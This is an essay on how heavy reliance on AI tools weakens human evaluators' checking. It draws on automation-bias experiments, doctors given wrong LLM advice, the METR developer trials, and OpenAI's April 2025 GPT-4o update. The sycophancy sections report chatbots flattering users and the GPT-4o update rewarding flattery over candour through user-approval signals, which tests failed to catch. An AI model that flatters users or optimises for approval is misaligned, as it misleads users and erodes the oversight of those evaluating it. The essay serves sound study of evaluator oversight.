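If learning a plant takes two years, an inspector on a three-year tour has only one year at full knowledge. She has three on a five-year tour and eight on a ten-year tour. Suppose that she finds 50 per cent of faults while she is learning and 70 per cent afterwards. These percentages are invented, but they show how the benefit of a longer stay shrinks:

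| Length of stay | Share of faults found, averaged over the stay |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 57 per cent |
| 5 years | 62 per cent |
| 10 years | 66 per cent |

Going from five years to ten raises the average by only four percentage points. If the longer stay also made her about 6 per cent less likely, on average, to report what she found, the gain would disappear. The calculation leaves out the effect of empty posts, which was the NRC's main worry. It also assumes that she never stops noticing things, and the Florida results give some reason to doubt that.

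An organisation can also get some of the benefit of rotation without losing what its inspectors know. The annual week at another plant is meant to do this. One resident inspector told GAO that some inspections are subjective, such as judging whether a plant is clean, and that seeing other plants helps an inspector decide what counts as clean enough.

### Rotating people who all use the same models

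The nuclear rules deal mainly with an inspector's ties to a site and its staff. They would suit an embedded evaluator, who may eat lunch with the developer's staff for months. They are less useful for an outside evaluator who has never met the staff but uses their model all day, because her familiarity is with the product.

The restaurant study is probably the closest match. Its likely explanation is a loss of attention, which does not require the inspector to like anybody. But an inspector sees a kitchen a few times a year, while an evaluator may use a model a hundred times a day. These studies don't show whether the evaluator would lose attention faster or learn so much about the model that she would find more faults despite any lost attention.

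Rotation also depends on the replacement being new to what they inspect. A new resident inspector has usually not spent the last three years working at the plant, but a new AI evaluator may well have spent that time using the same model as her predecessor, or an earlier version of it, because most people in the field rely on the same few models. She would perhaps be new to the developer's staff, but she would already be used to how the model behaves.

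An evaluation team could instead rotate the tools its evaluators use. An evaluator might use a rival's model for her everyday work for some months before judging this one, which would also give her a basis for comparison. She would still be used to any faults the two models share. To catch those, the team might need a few testers who seldom use such models, alongside colleagues who know them well. It would have to record straight away what the newcomers find odd, since in Florida the difference had appeared by the second visit.

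## Pilots, doctors and automated aids: how reliance weakens checking

Restaurant inspectors in Florida probably reported less on a second visit because they paid less attention. Psychologists have studied a similar lapse in people who supervise machines, such as pilots with an autopilot. Nobody knows exactly what a restaurant inspector missed, but in a laboratory the researchers decide when the machine fails, so they know which failures each person missed.

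### Missing the failures of a steady machine

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported one of the earliest of these experiments. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants also had to spot the malfunctions that the routine missed.

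For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with a constant routine were substantially worse than the others at spotting malfunctions it had missed. Some of the constant routines caught only a low share, so predictability may make people stop looking even when the machine isn't very good.

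The participants caught failures very efficiently when they only had to watch the aircraft's systems, whether or not the routine was constant. So they were able to spot the failures, but often missed them when they also had to attend to steering and fuel.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 student volunteers use a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics* (2000). The computer monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. It was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who relied on their instruments alone did better than those with the computer.

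Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the aid did not warn them of it (an error of omission) or to follow the aid's advice when it is wrong (an error of commission). An AI evaluator would make an error of omission if she overlooked a security hole because the model's code review did not mention it. She would make an error of commission if she accepted the model's explanation that a serious test failure was only a formatting problem.

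Professional experience does not obviously protect people from relying too much on automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a research review, cites a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. The pilots may have been complacent, or they may have learned correctly that automation usually works.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, describe complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems in which attention is central. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. Someone who receives a recommendation may not check the raw data behind it.

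Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. An evaluation team therefore shouldn't assume that a reminder to check the model's work will be enough, or that two colleagues who read the same model-written summary will catch each other's oversights.

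Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied how people come to accept a wrong answer. They trained 88 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, a program suggested a diagnosis, and the student could open tank levels, flow rates and graphs to check it before approving the repair. The researchers warned the students to check every diagnosis. The program then gave at least five correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

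Of the eleven students who approved the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one, and the readings contradicted the program. When the researchers asked them afterwards what they had seen, four of the five seemed to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. A log showing that an evaluator opened a transcript could therefore mislead a supervisor who audits the work, because it does not prove that the evaluator read the transcript critically.

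### Trust that matches reliability

Some trust in an aid is sensible if the aid is usually right. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the act of using that help. She can have one without the other, for instance when she trusts an aid but has no time to switch it on.

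Poorly calibrated trust can be too high or too low. People who trust an aid too much tend to misuse it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People who trust an aid too little may refuse to use a good one, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers.

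A user's trust in a system can match its average reliability and still be wrong for each task. Suppose a model is right 98 per cent of the time when it summarises a document, but only 80 per cent of the time when it counts events in a long log. A user who expects it to be right 90 per cent of the time on both tasks will waste effort checking summaries and let bad counts through. Lee and See would say her trust has low functional specificity, because it does not distinguish between the things the system does. Trust can also have low temporal specificity, meaning that it does not keep up with changes in the system, as might happen when a developer updates a model overnight.

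Checking less is not always a mistake. If checking an answer takes five minutes, repairing the damage from a wrong one takes 100 minutes, and one answer in 100 is wrong, then checking 100 answers takes 500 minutes and saves at most 100. An ordinary user should therefore skip most checks, but an evaluator measuring the model's error rate cannot, because her count will omit any errors she did not look for. If she uses the model all day as an efficient user would, she may carry the habit of skipping checks into her evaluation.

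### What people learn from seeing a failure

People seem to check an automated aid more thoroughly if they have experienced its failures than if they have only been warned about them. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an earlier experiment in which some participants encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only warned that these could occur. The first group later checked the program's diagnoses more thoroughly.

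Reichenbach and colleagues found a similar effect on errors. Half of their students saw the program give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The students also differed in how many correct diagnoses they saw before the final, wrong one.

| Earlier experience | Followed the wrong advice after 5 correct diagnoses | Followed it after 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had never seen the program fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
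| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20 per cent of the students who had never seen a failure followed the wrong advice, compared with 5 per cent of those who had. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Students made slightly fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, so there was no sign that longer use steadily made them more gullible. However, the longest session lasted about two hours, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of using a model for two years.

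The protection can also be narrow. Bahner and colleagues used a version of the same spacecraft task with 24 students, one of whom they later excluded. During training, half of the students experienced two faults for which the program raised no alarm, while the others were only warned that it could fail. In the main session the program missed a fault, and 80 per cent of the students who had only been warned overlooked it, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed faults in training. At the next missed alarm the two groups were almost level, at 22 and 18 per cent, presumably because the warned students had learned from the first one.

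The program then raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. This time 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups, so learning to doubt the program when it raised no alarm had not taught them to doubt its diagnoses.

An evaluator who has caught a model inventing references might likewise check every reference but accept its arithmetic without checking. Her manager could show her examples of both failures before she starts. But this works only for known failures, and part of an evaluator's job is to find unknown ones.

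### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Doctors make better subjects than students for our purposes because their job is to reach judgements. They also increasingly use language models, the type of system most AI evaluators test.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

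The doctors given flawed recommendations scored 73 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Neither the course nor the freedom to ignore the model was enough to protect them from the errors. The researchers planted the errors, so the result does not depend much on how good ChatGPT-4o was.

But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap could be because one group received less good advice, not because bad advice misled anybody. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals in simulated diagnosis that also measured accuracy without advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline. The review also reports that people defer more when an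 answer is harder to check.

Expertise in the subject helps less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

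| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82 per cent | 46 per cent |

When the system's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still erred more than half the time. They had experience reading mammograms but none using the system, which was fictitious. An AI evaluator may instead have thousands of hours of experience with the model and much less in the subject she is asking it about, such as virology.

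### When the advice comes with evidence

Models often cite sources, which should make their answers easier to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. The doctors first answered multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, and could change their own.

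The doctors' accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent with CORA's help, and only one doctor did worse. But in 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have been more willing to see the citations as support for it. The result still suggests a risk for evaluators who read model-written summaries with links to the underlying logs. The links help if evaluators use them to test the summary, but they could also make a wrong summary more convincing.

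### Being wrong together

People can also agree with a machine's wrong answer without having been misled by it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with an AI system that was not a language model. The system displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched that prediction in 93 of the 120.

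In 81 of the 93 cases, the diagnosis without AI had also been wrong, so these errors are weaker evidence of automation bias than they first appear. The other 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong, while 477 of the assisted readings changed from wrong to right. Some tissue samples were probably hard for everybody. Alberdi (2009) had warned that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people make mistakes with computer support, and so lead organisations to the wrong remedy. If an evaluator and a model both miss a subtle fault, taking the model away will not help the evaluator find it.

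Doctors may also defer less in ordinary clinical work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics in which researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show how the doctors would have responded to a bad recommendation.

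Doctors can also trust a model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model either did not know how to get good answers from it or did not believe them. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), reviews published in 2026 find that, on average, doctors with language models do better than doctors without them on several measures of diagnosis, though the effects vary and the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

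### Finding polyps without the AI

Most of these experiments measure what people do while an aid is running. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when doctors who regularly use an aid have to work without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can highlight suspicious spots on the screen.

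Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 patients at four Polish centres, all examined without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after, a fall of 6 percentage points. The fall could plausibly have been as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5, according to the confidence interval reported by the medical news service HMP Global Learning Network.

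The researchers did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so something else that changed at the centres, such as the workload, may have contributed. Different patients were examined before and after, although the decline remained when the researchers allowed for age and sex. We also can't tell from the study whether the doctors had lost skill or were just searching less carefully. Three months seems a short time for a doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like, so I would not read the result as proof of lost skill.

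Either explanation would be a problem for an evaluator. If she normally lets a model read her logs, she may do it badly when she has to read them herself, for instance when the model under investigation wrote them. Her employer could check for this by giving her some logs with known faults every few months and asking her to work through them unaided.

### What 2,000 good sessions can show

Even a user who checks everything may have too little experience to judge a model's worst failures. Suppose that a model fails badly once in 10,000 sessions, and that an evaluator has used it for 2,000. That is eight sessions a day for a working year of 250 days. If every session carries the same risk, her chance of never having seen a bad failure is:

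(1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.82

So about 82 per cent of people with her experience would have seen no such failures. In a team of ten, roughly eight would never have seen the problem, and the other two might seem unlucky or overcautious. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, she would need about 30,000 sessions, or 15 years at the same pace.

Her record is much more informative about common failures:

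| True rate of bad failures | Chance of seeing none in 2,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98 per cent |

After 2,000 clean sessions, she can be almost certain that the model fails badly in fewer than 1 in 100 sessions of the kind she runs. But she can hardly distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a rate of 1 in 100,000. If she began by thinking these two equally likely, the clean sessions should raise her confidence in the safer rate only from 50 to about 54 per cent. The difference could be very important to everyone else, because over ten million sessions a day the model would fail badly about 1,000 times at the higher rate and 100 times at the lower one.

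The calculation is generous to her because it assumes that she notices every failure and that her sessions resemble everybody else's. If she notices only half of the failures, her chance of noticing none rises to about 90 per cent. A model might also fail badly only when a user is in a mental health crisis, and an evaluator who uses it to write code could run a million sessions without seeing that failure.

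Evaluators can do better by pooling their records. Fifty people with 2,000 sessions each should expect about ten bad failures across their 100,000 sessions. The chance that none occur is about 1 in 22,000. The evaluators would still have to recognise the failures and write them down, and they would need to use the model for different things. A deliberate test can be even more efficient, because the tester can concentrate on situations where she suspects the model will fail.

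### From using an aid to judging it

The pilots and doctors in these studies were using an aid for their own tasks, and nobody asked them whether it was safe enough to release. They also had nothing to lose by criticising it. The experiments therefore show that reliance can make people less likely to find a fault, but not whether people report the faults they find.

These findings apply most directly to an evaluator who uses a model to carry out the evaluation itself, for example to read transcripts, because she is in much the same position as the students with the diagnostic program. They apply less directly to someone who drafts emails with the model in the morning and tries to make it fail in the afternoon, because looking for failures is then her only task. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people did this well when they had nothing else to do. Evaluators may therefore be able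 to keep much of their vigilance by setting aside time for testing instead of relying on themselves to notice faults during other work.

An evaluator's own work with the model could still affect her verdict if she draws on it as evidence. The closest thing to a verdict in these experiments is Reichenbach and colleagues' survey of how trustworthy students found the diagnostic program. Students who had seen no failures rated it higher as the session went on. Students who had seen it fail at the start trusted it less, and their ratings did not catch up during the next 20 correct diagnoses. Both groups were rating the same program, but they had seen slightly different samples of its behaviour. By the same reasoning, a heavy user may judge a model too kindly after good luck or too harshly after a bad experience.

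Language models may also be harder to judge than cockpit alarms because they write fluently. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it identified did not test this directly.

A better test for our purposes would have heavy and occasional users of a model estimate how often it fails at certain tasks, then compare their estimates with the true rate. METR ran a related study in which experienced software developers judged how much AI tools were helping them.

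## Experienced users who misjudged their tool: the METR developer trial

In 2025 METR ran a trial to measure how AI tools affect the speed of experienced software developers. When asked, the developers estimated that the tools had cut the time their tasks took by 20 per cent, but the tools had actually increased it by 19 per cent.

### A coin toss for each task

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, who had worked on their project for an average of five years. They knew AI tools less well than their own code. Before the trial, 93 per cent had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44 per cent had used Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them used in the trial.

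Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help; otherwise they could not use generative AI. They logged their working time, including time spent on changes after a colleague reviewed the code, and usually recorded their screens. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours on average.

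METR also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39 per cent less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38 per cent less |
| Developers' forecast before each task | 24 per cent less |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 20 per cent less |
| Measured effect | 19 per cent more |

Suppose a task would take 100 minutes without AI and takes 119 with it. A developer who believes AI cut her time by 20 per cent must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. She knows how long she worked, but she did the task only once, so she has to estimate how long it would have taken without AI.

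METR measured the slowdown from the developers' own time logs, so the developers had recorded the evidence against their own impression. Where METR could compare the logs with screen recordings, the two gave almost the same slowdown, 24 and 25 per cent. But each developer had completed only about 15 tasks of varying length, which made a pattern hard to see. Some may also have forgotten details, since METR held its exit interviews between one day and about six weeks after a developer's last task. An evaluator could likewise write down every failure she sees and still form the wrong overall impression if nobody adds them up.

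The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, and they had some idea of where AI would be most useful. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown was larger where they expected smaller savings. But they were wrong about how good the tool was overall. If evaluators are similar, a heavy user may be able to identify a model's relative weaknesses but still judge poorly whether it meets a fixed standard.

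### How METR calculated the 19 per cent

Simply dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34 per cent. But by chance the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder. The developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group.

METR therefore used a regression that allows for each task's expected difficulty:

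log(actual time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the coin toss allowed AI and 0 if it did not. The coefficient δ captures how actual times rise with forecast times, and β captures the difference that allowing AI makes to tasks with the same forecast. The developers made their forecasts before the coin toss, so the toss could not have influenced them. The logarithms make the effect proportional, so that AI adds twice as many minutes to a task that is twice as long. To turn β into a percentage, METR calculated:

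effect = e^β − 1

A 19 per cent slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.174. METR (2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent more time.

### Why slower work may have felt faster

The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the code changes that Cursor generated. One spent at least an hour trying to use AI to solve a problem before discarding the result and doing the work by hand. In the recordings METR analysed, developers with AI spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4 per cent waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than they did without AI.

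This may have made the work feel easier. One developer said that using AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. People who find a task less tiring might assume that it took less time, but METR did not test this. After the trial, 69 per cent of the developers kept using Cursor, so they probably got some benefit other than speed.

The misjudgement may also have caused some of the delay. Developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks where the coin toss allowed it, so one who realised that it was slowing her down could have stopped.

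### Objections to the trial

Sixteen people is a small sample. When Becker and colleagues allowed for chance in which developers they had recruited, the confidence interval widened somewhat. They got similar results when they estimated the effect in several other ways, but they do not claim that their participants represent most developers. The slowdown is therefore less certain than the misjudgement. Even if AI had made no difference to the time taken, the developers would have overestimated its benefit by 20 percentage points.

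Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, objected that these tools have a steep learning curve, so developers still learning Cursor might be slow at first and faster later. METR's data give this only limited support. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial slowed down about as much as those who had not, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI also made little difference to the result.

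One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer said they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. That developer had been slower with AI, and including them cut the estimated speed-up for experienced users from about 25 per cent to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether experience with Cursor makes people faster with AI. METR adds that heavy users may get worse at working without AI, which would make the tool look more helpful than it is.

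The learning curve could explain why the developers were slow, but not why they failed to notice that they were. Most of them had used language models for tens or hundreds of hours. An AI evaluator, though, may have used them for thousands, and may have learned to judge the models' effect on their work more accurately. The trial had too few people with that much experience to show whether this happens.

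The models are also long out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and did most of the tasks in February and March 2025. METR replied that these were among the best models available at the time and that its result did not imply later models would slow anybody down.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time many developers were using agents that could carry out whole programming tasks. The trial had 57 participants, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why it did not give a reliable answer.

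| Group | Estimated effect of AI on time | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19 per cent more | 2 per cent more to 39 per cent more |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18 per cent less | 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4 per cent less | 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both are also compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers did not want to do half of their work without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. Another developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but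 that would otherwise take 20.

An invented example shows how refusals can distort the result. Ten developers each need 100 minutes for a task without AI, and six of them need 95 minutes with it. The other four use AI heavily and refuse to join a trial in which they might have to work without it. The table shows two possibilities for these four.

| Developers (invented figures) | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI, if it helps the refusers a lot | Minutes with AI, if it slows the refusers down |
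|---|---|---|---|
| Six who take part | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Four who refuse | 100 | 40 | 120 |
| Average for all ten | 100 | 73 | 105 |

The trial measures only the six developers who take part, so it finds that AI saves 5 per cent of their time in both cases. Across all ten developers, AI saves an average of 27 per cent if it helps the refusers a lot, but makes the work take 5 per cent longer if it slows them down.

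METR believes its second trial was closer to the first possibility and that its estimates are therefore likely a lower bound. That depends on the refusers being at least roughly right about how much AI helps them. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since the developers' general impression was wrong. But it also found that AI did better on the tasks where they expected it to help most, which supports METR's view.

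Dropping tasks after random assignment can bias the comparison between work with and without AI, whereas refusing to join leaves the comparison fair for those who take part. One participant in the second trial completed none of the tasks for which AI was barred. If developers abandon mainly their hardest tasks in that group, the remaining ones will be easier, and AI will look less useful than it is.

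Sunk reliance can therefore interfere with measurement, because the people most committed to a tool are the hardest to observe without it. However, a refusal does not prove that a developer's judgement is biased, because the tool may really save her hours of dull work. METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, and partly to its decision to cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

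An AI company would run into the same difficulty if it asked its evaluators to volunteer for a check of their unaided judgement. The heaviest users of the model would be the most likely to decline, and the company would most need to check their judgement. It could avoid this by making occasional work without the model a condition of the job.

### Later evidence on speed

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Asked hypothetically, the median respondent said they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep access for a month. METR considers the salary answers weak evidence of AI's value, partly because they varied enormously and because employers, not employees, receive most of the benefit.

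METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they knew about the first trial and corrected their estimates in the right direction, though they may have overcorrected or had different work. If METR is right, concrete evidence of past misjudgements may help people more than the general warnings that failed in the automation experiments. METR also recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about the gains rather than the people using the tools.

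AI tools can create work for people other than the user. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but the companies' software output did not rise to match. When programmers used agents, their colleagues took longer to review the code and asked for revisions more often. A programmer who judged an agent only by how quickly she finished her own part would miss this extra work.

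METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anybody to give up AI, which removes a major reason to refuse to take part. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others had achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the design compares one model with another, it cannot show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

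### Users who prefer flattering answers

The developers misjudged how a tool affected their time. Users may also give higher ratings to answers that make their judgement worse, for example when a sycophantic chatbot flatters them or agrees with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments about personal conflicts.

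In the first, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined being the person whom most readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. The researchers randomly gave them an AI answer that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not.

| Effect of the sycophantic answers, compared with the others | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
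|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62 per cent higher | 25 per cent higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28 per cent lower | 10 per cent lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9 per cent higher | 9 per cent higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the imagined disputes, the other answer told people they were wrong, so some of the difference may come from disliking criticism as well as liking flattery. Participants also gave their ratings after a single answer or conversation, and someone who used the same chatbot for months might tire of its praise or come to depend on it.

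Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that depended on their values. In one example, a user asked Claude for the exact wording of every romantic message and apparently sent the messages unchanged. Severe cases of the most common problem, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

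The researchers then examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a thumbs up more often than the average conversation. The data were observational, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The researchers could also usually tell only that a conversation might weaken someone's judgement, not whether it had. But their finding fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which randomly assigned people to receive flattering answers.

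Both studies were mainly about personal matters, which often have no clear right answer. An evaluator is less likely to be misled when she asks the model whether a program runs than when she asks whether her tests are thorough enough. Praise for her tests might make her more confident in them and also raise her opinion of the model, so her satisfaction with its answers should not count as evidence that it is reliable.

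### Judging speed and judging safety

METR's trial showed that experienced developers could misjudge how a tool affected their own speed. METR did not ask them whether the tool was safe, and they might have judged that more accurately. Although they overestimated how much time AI saved, 75 per cent said they read every line of the AI-written code they used, and all of them said they had to modify it. They apparently thought the tool was useful but did not trust its work. An evaluator could likewise overestimate how much a model helps her while remaining alert to its faults.

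Safety could also be harder to judge than speed. The developers could check their impression against a log of every task, but an evaluator may never have encountered the rare failure that matters most. The trial is most relevant to evaluations of how much a model speeds up people's work. Anthropic has tried to measure this partly by surveying its own staff.

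## Testers who noticed what the metrics missed: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

METR's developers misjudged a tool they were using for their own work, but some of OpenAI's testers were more accurate in April 2025, when the company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Automated tests and a trial with users favoured the update, but these testers felt something about it was off. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

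### How the model became flattering

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains model updates. In the last stage, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reward correct or safe answers, and others reward answers that users like. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves after training.

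The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In a post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

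An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone choosing to reward flattery. A user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the total is:

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

| Weight on thumbs (invented figures) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
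|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer until the weight on thumbs passes one third, and the flattering one after that.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Its experts also spent a lot of time talking to each new model, a practice the company informally called "vibe checks".

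| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users liked it |
| Vibe checks | How the model felt in conversation | Some experts said it felt slightly off |

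None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this mistake. It measured users' approval, partly through the same thumbs ratings that OpenAI had added to training. A model that has learned to please users at the expense of candour will probably score better on such a test.

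*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the testers' objections in more detail. Users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language.

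The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem but did not record it as a formal test result. If the employees are right, though, the company had a more useful warning than vague unease.

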